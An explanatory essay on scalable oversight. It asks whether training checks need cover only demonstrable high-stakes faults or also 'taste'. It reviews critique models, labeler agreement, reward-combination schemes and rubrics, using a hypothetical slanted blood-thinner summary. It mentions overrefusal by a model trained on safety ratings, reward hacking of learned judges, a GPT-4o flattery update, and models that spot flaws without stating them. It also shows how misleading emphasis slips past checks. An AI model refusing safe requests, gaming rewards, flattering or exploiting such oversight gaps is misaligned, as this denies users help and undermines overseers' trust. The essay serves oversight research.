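# Whether scalable oversight must judge taste or only checkable, high-stakes failures

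## What counts as a checkable failure, and what counts as taste?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to evaluate. It is needed because developers train language models using human judgments. People judge a model's output, and training shifts the model towards the kind of output they approved. This works only if they can tell good work from bad. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) noted that it takes a lot of effort and expertise to fully establish that a piece of code is correct or that a claim about the world is true.

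The difficulty grows as the systems improve. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved* that his field still works "on easy mode", because researchers can read and understand what their models produce. He expects that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once researchers can't do this. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives one reason to expect this. More capable systems produce more complex work, such as more elaborate experiments, which is harder to judge. Judging more outputs also costs more, even when an expert could judge every one. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, counts the cost of paying experts as a separate difficulty.

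*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave an early statement of the problem, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants an office they would still be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the developers reward something quicker to check, such as the absence of visible dirt. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug then gets the full reward.

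In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, which has become a standard definition. They also described a way to study the problem before such systems exist. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. A simplified first trial replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. Participants who could chat with an unreliable assistant were about ten percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they were without it. The field is still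 mostly at this experimental stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production.

### Preference learning, reward models and critique models

Preference learning relies on the fact that people often find it easier to choose between two pieces of work than to produce or score one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the example of a simulated body with many joints and a shape very unlike a human's, which a person can neither steer nor judge movement by movement. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person picks the better of two short clips of a system's behaviour, without having to give a reason. With a language model, the person chooses between two answers to the same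 request in the same way.

A reward model is a second model that learns to predict those choices. It assigns each output a score r, and the usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers output A to output B with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to choose A or B. A one-point lead for A means that people choose it about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The developers then train the main model to produce outputs with high scores. As *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes, they can repeat the process by gathering new behaviour, asking people for new choices, refitting the scores and training the model further. Reward models cost less than human judges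 and can score vastly more outputs than people could read, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that such cheap judges are less accurate than expensive human oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge. A single score also loses information about why people prefer an output. If a reader prefers one medical answer because its dosage is right and another because its first sentence is lively, the score doesn't distinguish between those reasons.

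A critique model writes out what is wrong with an output, and a human evaluator decides whether the criticism holds. This approach assumes that confirming a flaw somebody has pointed to is easier than finding it, which Saunders and colleagues illustrate with software bugs. The assumption is plainly right for some flaws. It is less obviously right for a criticism such as "this gives the wrong impression", which an evaluator may find no easier to confirm than to come up with.

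### Four complaints about one summary

Suppose a model summarises a medical article in one paragraph. The hypothetical article reports a trial of a new blood thinner for people with an irregular heartbeat. Patients took 5 milligrams twice a day. For every hundred patients, the drug prevented two strokes a year and caused two cases of serious bleeding. Four readers complain about the summary.

The first reader notices that the summary gives the dose of a blood thinner as 50 milligrams, ten times the intended amount. Anyone can find the error by comparing the summary with the article, and a patient who took that dose could die. The second reader finds "stoke" where the word should be "stroke". Anyone can confirm that error with a dictionary, and it harms nobody. The third reader finds the opening sentence dull. Another equally well-informed reader likes a plain opening, and it would be odd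 to insist that one of them is mistaken.

The fourth complaint is about emphasis. The summary has four sentences on strokes and gives the bleeding figures in half a sentence at the end. The figures are correct, but a reader may well conclude that bleeding is a minor risk, when the trial found as many extra bleeds as prevented strokes.

The first two complaints concern checkable failures, which are defects that someone can show to competent judges by an agreed procedure, such as comparing two documents or applying a written rule. The third concerns taste, a judgment of quality on which informed people can differ without either being mistaken. The fourth, that readers underrate the risk, is not about taste because it is either true or false, but no available procedure will settle it for this paragraph. It shares only one thing with the complaint about the dull opening, which is that both fall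 into the uncheckable remainder, everything in an output that no available check settles.

| Complaint | Can someone demonstrate it? | How much harm could it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Yes | Serious |
| Misspelling | Yes | Trivial |
| Dull opening | No, a matter of taste | Trivial |
| Emphasis that hides a risk | Hardly | Serious |

The table separates whether a failure can be checked from how serious it is, because people often confuse the two. The misspelling is easy to check but minor. The emphasis can be serious even though it is hard to check, so we can't dismiss uncheckable failures as style or assume that a careful checker would catch every serious one.

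A failure is high-stakes if it does so much harm that nobody can accept even one occurrence and correct it later. In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if only a system's average behaviour over a long period matters. His rough test multiplies the most harm one decision can do by the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what went wrong. If the product is small compared with everything at stake, the situation is low-stakes. A single wrong dose fails this test. Slanted emphasis is harder to classify, because one slanted paragraph may do little harm while a great many do a lot. Christiano allows that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

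Nobody disputes how to handle the first three complaints. An overseer must catch the wrong dose, a spelling checker can catch the misspelling, and readers' preferences can determine how lively an opening should be. The disagreement about the scope of scalable oversight is over the fourth complaint.

This kind of fault is common enough in medicine to have a name, "spin". *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) defines it as reporting that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results show, whether or not anyone intended it. Spin can sway specialists. In a randomised trial described in the systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, clinical oncology researchers who read trial abstracts with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial than those who read versions without it, by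 0.71 points on average. The confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be considerable or very small.

Language models have the problem too. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that models could identify spin in medical abstracts when asked to look for it, but still carried it over into the plain-language versions they wrote. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a finding about a specific group into a statement about a whole category, a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or a description into a recommendation. For clinical articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in medical experts' summaries of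 the same articles. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models in March 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

These studies also show that "hard to check" is a matter of degree. Peters and Chin-Yee made part of a vague fault checkable by agreeing on signs that a coder can look for. In *The presence of spin is commonly found in the abstracts*, reviewers similarly used a list of spin types and found selective reporting or overemphasis of favourable results in 10 of 16 review papers on robot-assisted knee surgery. But a coding scheme detects only the signs on its list. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether the broader claim was warranted. The blood-thinner summary could pass their test, with every result in the past tense and every number in place, and still mislead its reader about bleeding.

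### Why a fault can escape checking

Several quite different things can make a quality of an output uncheckable, and it matters which of them is at work.

Sometimes there is no fact to find. Further study of the dull opening will reveal only how many readers dislike it. But if a journal requires every summary to begin with the main result, an opening that breaks the rule becomes a checkable failure, however it reads. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on how to test AI systems, makes a related distinction between tasks that are hard to evaluate because nobody has settled what the goal is and tasks where it is hard to find out whether the system reached the goal. Researchers tend to call both kinds "fuzzy", which hides the difference. Bowkis and colleagues describe fuzzy tasks as lacking clear criteria, so that "reasonable experts may disagree". Yet one of their examples is deciding whether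 a picture contains a bus, which almost everyone gets right even though hardly anyone could write down an exact rule for it.

In other cases the fact exists, but establishing it would be impractical or too dangerous. A publisher could find out whether the summary misleads people about bleeding by giving two versions to several hundred patients and asking each to estimate the risk, but no publisher will do this for every paragraph. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a diet can be invented in a sentence but would take years to test. He also notes that preparation can make checking easier. A mathematics problem becomes trivial to mark once there is an answer key, and a program becomes easier to check once someone has written good tests for it. Charlie Griffin, in *Automating alignment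 may be harder than automating capabilities*, gives the example of a superintelligent system, whose safety it would be too dangerous to test directly by releasing it and watching for a catastrophe.

A fact can also be beyond a particular judge's ability to check. Bowman and colleagues imagine people without medical training seeking sound medical advice from a model trained on more research than any one clinician has read, along with a lot of outdated and debunked material. A specialist might spot a bad answer in seconds, but these people can't check it, just as someone who knows nothing about bleeding can't check the blood-thinner summary. Hiring a better judge solves the problem only if one exists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert's ability and proposes combining weak signals from many experts, since a specialist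 who can't name the right answer can often still rule out a wrong one.

Finally, some faults become visible only across many outputs. Putting the bleeding risk last in one summary is defensible, because something has to come last. If a model puts it last in ten thousand summaries, that is a bias, and an evaluator who reads them one at a time may approve every one. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, more than half of the original abstracts (108 of 200) already contained a broad conclusion, so finding one in a single summary is weak evidence about the model that wrote it, and the tendency became apparent only when the cases were counted. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same worry about safety research done by AI systems. Systems with shared training may share their errors, so an overall assessment that treats their findings as independent can be badly wrong even if no single piece of evidence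 is.

Looking harder is pointless only in the first of these cases. But evaluators have difficulty telling the cases apart, which is a problem for an overseer. "I would have put the bleeding earlier" and "I would have opened with something livelier" sound similar, and in preference data, where people give no reasons, both appear as a choice of one text over another.

### The two positions

The strongest version of the narrow view is that, for safety, scalable oversight needs to catch only the high-stakes failures that competent judges can demonstrate. On this view, everything else is either a real difference of taste or harm that builds up slowly enough for preference learning and later correction to handle.

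On the wide view, manipulation, sabotage and grave misjudgment can occur entirely in matters that no available check can settle. An overseer who leaves those matters to preference learning would therefore fail to guard against serious harm where it is hardest to notice.

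## How well do human evaluators separate flaws from preferences?

Both positions assume that somebody can tell a flaw from a preference. On the narrow view, an overseer has to know which complaints are safe to ignore, and the wide view matters only if some complaints that look like preferences are really flaws. In practice, this distinction is usually made by a labeler, a contractor who reads a model's outputs and rates them for training. Saunders and colleagues ran the founding study of critiques as an aid to labelers on open-ended text. Their labelers had to find flaws and say how much each one mattered.

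### The 2022 critique experiment

The task was topic-based summarisation. A person or a model reads a passage, such as a short story or a news article, and writes up to a paragraph in answer to a request like "Summarize the tension in the story." The researchers trained language models to write critiques, using labelers' critiques as examples.

The main experiment used three summaries for each request. A model wrote one, a labeler wrote an honest one, and the same labeler wrote another with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to spot. Six other labelers then reviewed the summaries, two to each. One of the two worked alone, while the other saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with a score for how helpful it was likely to be.

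The reviewers listed every flaw they could think of and graded each one as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as bad as the one before. They also put each flaw in a category: coverage (missing information), accuracy (wrong information), coherence (poor or confusing writing) or other. None of these categories separated personal preferences from faults.

| Measure | Working alone | With model critiques |
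|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which the labeler reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the misleading summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The rise from 54% to 78% doesn't prove that labelers became more accurate, because they may have accepted complaints they should have rejected. The planted flaws are better evidence, since someone had written down the right answer in advance. The standard error on each of those two figures is about 5 points, so the improvement is probably real. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also accepted nearly the same share of critiques in both conditions, which suggests that the extra critiques weren't much worse than the ones labelers found on their own. Even so, labelers with help missed more than half of the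 planted flaws, in a task that took them around ten minutes at most.

This result is limited evidence in the dispute about scope because the experiment measured only how well people find checkable failures. The labelers who planted the flaws had instructions to do things like contradict the passage or leave out an important detail, and they then had to write the flaw down. Every planted flaw was therefore one the labeler could state and defend, which excluded paragraphs that mislead in a way nobody can demonstrate.

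### Where the labelers' own preferences came in

Most of the critiques that labelers added with the model's help were minor, and most were about coverage. Labelers also reported more major and critical flaws and more accuracy flaws, but these increases were smaller.

Complaints about coverage are hard to classify because they combine a fact with a judgment. One published sample is a two-sentence summary of Noël Oakeshott's family. It mentions that she had four children, and several of the model's critiques were requests for their names. Anyone can check that the names are missing, but a reader could reasonably think a two-sentence summary doesn't need them. The reviewer marked every one of these requests as helpful. Coverage complaints would also include a complaint that the blood-thinner summary plays down bleeding, and most complaints about a slanted selection of facts.

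In the random samples that Saunders and colleagues published, the severity grades look too unreliable to separate trivial omissions from dangerous ones. One misleading summary said "judges" where the passage had the police. Its author graded the error as minor, but the labeler who found it with help graded it as major. Another said that soldiers took away a girl's mother, when in the passage they took her father. A labeler working alone called this a major error and rated the summary 5 out of 7. A labeler with critiques called it critical but gave the summary 7, the mark for a perfect answer, which must have been a slip. A third labeler recorded as a major inaccuracy that a character had run to a golf cart instead of walking. These samples are too few to estimate a rate, but they include careless mistakes, differences of opinion about importance, and what looks like nitpicking, all recorded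 on the same four-point scale.

This is a particular problem for the view that oversight should catch only serious failures. Someone has to judge how serious each error is, and that judgment may be less reliable than finding the error.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective way to tell whether a summary or a critique was good, and that some of the critiques labelers found with help were unimportant or nitpicky. They also noted that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

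Two further assumptions matter more here. The first is that people's preferences can be reconciled. If labelers want different things from a summary, every summary may draw criticism from someone, so training a model to avoid criticism may have no clear target. Saunders and colleagues still saw a use for critiques in this situation, because each labeler could pick out the complaints they cared about without having to find them all. The second assumption is that a fault can be put into words, which their measurements gave some reason to doubt.

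### What 75% agreement can mean

When two labelers compared the same pair of critiques, they preferred the same one about 75% of the time, and the rate was about the same for pairs of summaries. That is halfway between chance (50%) and perfect agreement. The labelers may have disagreed because some of them made mistakes or because the task is subjective, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

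Suppose that one item in each pair really is better, and that each labeler picks it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75.

The solution above one half is p = (1 + √0.5)/2, or about 0.85. On this reading, every comparison has a right answer and labelers choose wrongly about 15% of the time.

The same agreement rate could arise if nobody made mistakes. If about 85% of people like plain openings, 15% like lively ones, and everyone reports their own taste correctly, the chance that two people drawn at random agree is 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75. This is the same equation, but p is now the share of people with the more common taste. A third possibility is that half the pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and the other half are so close that people choose at random, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

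Better oversight could correct 15% of labelers' judgments if those judgments are mistakes. But if the labelers differ in taste, there is nothing to correct, and training on the majority's choice just overrides the minority.

Asking more people doesn't show whether labelers disagree because of errors or taste. If labelers err independently at this rate, the majority of five would be right about 97% of the time. But if the disagreement comes from a split in taste, the majority would report the more common taste just as often, and the result would look just as authoritative. In an earlier experiment, Saunders and colleagues used groups of five unassisted people as a stand-in for the truth. By that standard, human-written critiques made a single labeler more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise. The researchers dropped the set-up because it needed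 so much labeling.

Researchers could help separate random slips from settled tastes by giving labelers the same pair again after they had forgotten it. If all the disagreement came from slips, labelers would match their own earlier choices 75% of the time, as often as they agree with each other. If it all came from tastes, they would make the same choice every time. At 90%, slips in about 5% of ratings would explain the inconsistency, and labelers' tastes would have to split roughly 90 to 10 to explain the rest of the disagreement between them.

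Labelers can disagree consistently over time and still be disagreeing because one of them is wrong. Someone who knows nothing about bleeding will approve a summary with the wrong blood-thinner dose every time they see it. To catch such errors, researchers have to ask labelers for their reasons and show those reasons to the people who disagreed. A labeler who changes sides on learning that the dose is wrong had made a mistake. If two labelers understand each other's reasons and still differ, taste becomes the likelier explanation. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggested that critiques could bring labelers closer together by alerting them to a slur they hadn't recognised or an implication they had missed. A careful study would include some false reasons, since people may also change sides because a bad argument sounded good.

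### Recognising a poor answer without stating its flaw

Asking for reasons works only for faults that people can explain. Saunders and colleagues studied the corresponding problem in models by comparing their ability to predict whether an answer has a flaw (discrimination) with their ability to write down what the flaw is (critique).

Researchers measured the discriminator–critique gap by having a model write two answers to the same question and then choosing between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model scored as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe they were, and the researchers kept the answer that did better on those judgments. The gap is the difference in quality between the answers the two methods select. If the first method selects better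 answers, the model's score must reflect some information that its critiques don't convey.

On the summaries, scoring did better than critiques, and the gap stayed roughly constant from the smallest model to the largest. Scoring also did better on a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on long addition and a multiple-choice reading test. The comparison somewhat favored critiques, because a person checked them and nobody checked the scores. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the study, describes the models as knowing about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

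That wording covers two situations. The model may be unable to state a flaw, in which case it needs better training in explanation, or it may be able to state the flaw but not do so, which would make it worthless as an overseer. The gap may also be smaller than it appears. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and predict flaws because that labeler's answers often have them. The model would then be relying on a decent guess about who wrote the answer, without having found a flaw in it.

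People also can't always explain what they can do or recognize. Saunders and colleagues give the example of someone who can smile well for a photograph but has trouble explaining why another person's smile looks false. Similarly, an evaluator may sense that the blood-thinner summary gives the wrong impression, fail to find a false sentence, and say only that they'd have written it differently. Sorting complaints by whether the evaluator can give a reason would then misclassify a real flaw as a preference. Asking for reasons is a good way to expose mistakes, but it shouldn't be used to dismiss unexplained complaints as harmless.

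### Nitpicks and invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critique model, CriticGPT, is from the GPT-4 generation and now of historical interest, but their rating method directly addresses the missing ground truth. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Raters then answered separate questions about every critique, including whether it caught the described bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it reported a "fake problem", meaning a bug that wasn't there.

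On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time, even though the model's critiques contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs. When contractors edited the model's critiques, the number of nitpicks and invented bugs fell in between. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to contain both. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by changing the length of the critiques, but they didn't know which setting would be best for the labelers who use them.

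The agreement figures are more informative than the 75% from 2022 because they are reported separately for each question. Raters agreed much more on whether a critique had caught the described bug than on whether it contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed considerably more when the code had an inserted bug whose description they could read. Sharing that description seems to have removed disagreement that came from raters overlooking things. The comparison isn't a clean test, since the inserted bugs were also more severe on average, which may have made the better critique more obvious. Still, ratings were less consistent when raters had to decide whether a true complaint was worth making, which is the decision that separates flaws from preferences.

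High agreement can also be misleading. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When a second person reviewed such answers with a critique, they rated 24% of them poorly, compared with only 6% without a critique.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some raters may have accepted a weak criticism. But if even part of the difference is real, two people who both call an answer flawless have sometimes missed the same flaw.

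The contractors typically scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did, even though the questions were about software bugs. This is another hint of how preference affects these judgments.

McAleese and colleagues also revisited the gap between discrimination and critique. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A critique can therefore reveal a flaw that a score misses, but the researchers left the size and direction of the gap to future work.

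### Critiques of stories and papers since 2025

Code gives raters something definite to agree on. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for fiction in *Help Me Write a Story*. They damaged copies of 326 short stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences, or translating the text into German and back ten times. Eight models then gave feedback on the damaged and undamaged versions, and three people judged each piece of feedback in a sample of 1,920.

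Sometimes a model replied that the story was perfect as it was, and the judges had to say whether they agreed. The judges agreed with each other less on this question than on any other in the study. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of judges gave matching answers about 58% of the time, which by the arithmetic above would fit a population split 70 to 30. Rashkin and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how subjective it is to decide when a text is good enough.

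The damaged copies allow a partial check on that explanation. Judges accepted "perfect" for 58% of the undamaged stories and for between 30% and 42% of the damaged ones, depending on the type of damage. This suggests that the judgments depended to some extent on the damage and weren't purely a matter of taste. But a story can lose a sentence and still be good, and an undamaged story can be weak, so a "wrong" answer isn't necessarily an error.

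The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, mostly gave sensible advice but often missed the main problem. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 0.83 out of 1 on whether its suggestions would improve the story and 0.76 on whether they would fix the story's biggest issue. Asking a model to name the single problem in a story worked worse than asking for a list. The models commented more than the human judges on style and on adding or removing material, while the humans mentioned spelling, grammar and coherence more often and were more willing to find nothing wrong.

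In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), every model reviewing scientific papers criticised writing quality less often than human reviewers did, by 5.3 to 11.8 percentage points. This is evidence against the view that critique models generally focus too much on style. The balance between style and substance evidently depends on the kind of text and the instructions, so a developer can't correct for it with one general rule.

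*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. A system built on frontier models reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, alongside the human reviewers. Authors and reviewers then rated both the AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors, but also 0.38 points higher for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 points higher for containing technical errors of their own. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. But McAleese and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much weaker model, whose critiques were also good at finding errors and worse at judging which ones mattered.

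About 47% of responding reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and about 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

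## How would a training process check some defects and leave the rest to preference learning?

On the narrow view, developers would list the serious, demonstrable defects, check every output for them, and use a reward model to score everything else. Most of the tools for this already exist.

This training repeats four steps. The model writes several candidate outputs for the same request. Checkers, which may be programs, people or other models, look for each defect on the list. A reward model estimates how much people would like each candidate. The process then combines these results into one reward per candidate and adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-reward ones more likely.

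The adjustment depends on how the candidates compare with each other. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes a widely used method called GRPO. It samples 16 answers to each question and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It can therefore reinforce a bad answer if the others in the group scored even lower.

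### Gates and weighted sums

There are two main ways to combine the checks with the preference score. A gate rejects any output that fails a check and ranks the rest by preference. A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for each defect:

R = preference − Σ wᵢ·violationᵢ

Here violationᵢ is 1 if the output has defect i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is the number of points deducted for that defect.

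Suppose a model writes three summaries of the blood-thinner trial. Answer A is the most pleasant to read but makes one false claim. Answer B is duller and has no faults. Answer C passes every check, but its emphasis hides the bleeding risk.

| Answer | Preference score | False claims | Gate | Weight of 0.05 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | Rejected | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
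| C (slanted) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Winner | | | C | A | C |

The gate picks C. With a weight of 0.05, the penalty for the false claim is smaller than A's lead in preference, so A wins. Any weight above 0.1 puts C ahead of A, and any weight above 0.2 also puts B ahead of A. No weight puts B ahead of C, because the slant isn't on the list and C isn't penalized for it.

Under the GRPO formula, a weight of 0.3 gives advantages of about −1.2 for A, 0 for B and +1.2 for C, so training moves the model towards C, the slanted answer. With a weight of 0.05, B, the only answer without a fault, has the lowest advantage, at about −1.3, so training moves the model away from it.

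How much this matters depends on why C scored higher than B. If readers preferred C for its livelier prose, training over many groups will favour lively prose whether or not it's slanted. If they preferred C because it reassured them about the drug, training will produce more false reassurance.

A gate suits high-stakes failures because an answer can't make up for one by being pleasant. But it treats a misspelling like a wrong dose if both are on the list of defects. And when every candidate answer fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the group. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes choosing problems of moderate difficulty because very easy and very hard ones may both give little signal. A weighted sum still gives a signal when every answer fails, but it only subtracts points for each violation, so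 a pleasant enough answer can make up for them.

### What published systems check

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) described an early system that adds explicit checks to a preference score. The two Chinese reports from 2025 divide the work differently.

| Report | What has its own check | What a learned judge of quality decides |
|---|---|---|
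| Mu and colleagues | Refusing or complying, disallowed content, judgmental tone | Helpfulness |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Answers in maths and logic, tests for code, format, mixing of languages, safety | Helpfulness of answers to general questions |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Maths, logic, code, explicit instructions, unsupported claims, safety | Creative writing and open-ended answers |

Mu and colleagues started with a reward model trained only on how helpful people found an answer. They used a language model to estimate how likely each of a set of "propositions" was to be true, where a proposition is a yes-or-no statement such as "Response contains a short apology." They then added a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward model's score.

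They fitted the weights instead of guessing them. For each request they generated four answers whose correct order followed from the written policy, and then chose weights that made this loss as small as possible on average over pairs of answers:

max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer)).

The loss is zero only if the better answer scores at least one point higher. Fitting the weights therefore guards against a value like the 0.05 above, which leaves an answer with a false claim ranked first. It can't help with answer C, because no proposition describes that answer's fault, so there is no weight to adjust.

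The researchers compared three models without knowing which one had written each answer. The model trained with rules avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and refused 3.0% of safe requests. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided disallowed content 100% of the time but refused 15.3% of safe requests. An earlier version of the human-rated model had refused every safe request in the test set, because the ratings contained too few examples of refusals that deserved a low score. Explicit checks therefore seem to convey a policy more reliably than preferences do when somebody can write the policy down.

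The checkers also make mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer a sum to a gate. The largest grader in this study judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest only 43.8%. If ten checks were each right 93.6% of the time on a faultless answer and erred independently, a gate that required all ten to pass would reject that answer about half the time.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the scoring method depends mostly on the type of question. A maths problem gets a rule-based score for its final answer and format. DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models for such reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them (reward hacking). A general question gets a score from either a helpfulness model or a safety model. The helpfulness model learned preferences from 66,000 pairs of answers, each compared four times by another DeepSeek model. If the blood-thinner summary went to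 the helpfulness model, nothing would check its facts separately.

DeepSeek used its preference score only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use might lead to reward hacking.

Moonshot's system comes closer to the narrow view. A trained judge checks answers sentence by sentence and flags factual claims that aren't supported by the material the model was given. Another layer catches answers in which the model falsely claims to have followed an instruction. The first check would presumably flag the wrong dose, but it would pass the slanted summary because the article supports every sentence in it.

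For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers using written criteria. According to a summary by the cloud company DigitalOcean, these include clarity, conversational fluency and a rule against opening with praise. That rule gives a checker a specific sign of flattery to look for. Flattery was the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, but the judging model may still weigh them against its own sense of quality, so breaking one doesn't automatically rule an answer out.

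Moonshot keeps retraining the judge on tasks with verifiable answers, in the hope that this will also improve its subjective judgments. This may not work, because a judge can get better at spotting failed code without getting better at noticing misleading emphasis. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, although it studied models that write answers, not models that judge them. Training on chat requests with a reward model improved maths and code nearly as much as training on maths with a verifier. But models trained with only a verifier stopped improving on open-ended tasks, whichever requests they were trained on. Developers who want good open-ended answers therefore seem to need some learned judgment of quality as well as checks for specific defects.

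### Turning part of taste into yes-or-no items

Since 2025, developers have increasingly tried to break that judgment up using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for an output, each graded separately. For the blood-thinner summary, the criteria might be that the text gives the number of bleeding cases, compares it with the number of strokes prevented, and avoids calling the risk minor. Grading these together would catch much of the fault in answer C, even though nobody could define "misleading emphasis" in general.

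Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write between 7 and 20 items for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. Another model graded each item as satisfied (1) or not (0). In one version of the method, the reward was the weighted share of satisfied items:

reward = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is the grade for item j. In a second version, the grader read the whole rubric but gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

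The second version worked better overall. Compared with training on a grader's overall mark without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench is graded with rubrics written by physicians, while the science test uses no rubrics, so the larger gain on HealthBench could partly reflect practice at satisfying rubrics.

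The items had to fit the question. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse because it missed what each question required. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, rubrics a model wrote from reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as rubrics written by people (34.8%). Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers led to only 32.0%, so somebody still has to know what a good answer contains.

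Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights gave more control but could be brittle. One possible reason is the weights they chose. An "essential" item was worth 1.0, an "important" one 0.7, an "optional" one 0.3, and avoiding a "pitfall" such as misinformation 0.9. An answer that contained misinformation could therefore make up the entire loss by satisfying three optional items. The low weight that let answer A win created the same problem.

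Newer systems use similar weighted sums. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, bases half the reward on a rubric score, a fifth each on format and citations, and a tenth on use of search. A report that lost every point for its citations could make up the loss by scoring 0.4 higher on the rubric, which runs from 0 to 1.

For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 (2026) replaced the reward model that gives a single score with one that writes an evaluation, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long* describes this evaluation as a detailed report written against a predefined rubric. Developers can inspect the reasons in the report, but the rubric still determines what the model evaluates.

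Checks and rubrics can also support each other. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions beat using either kind alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss.

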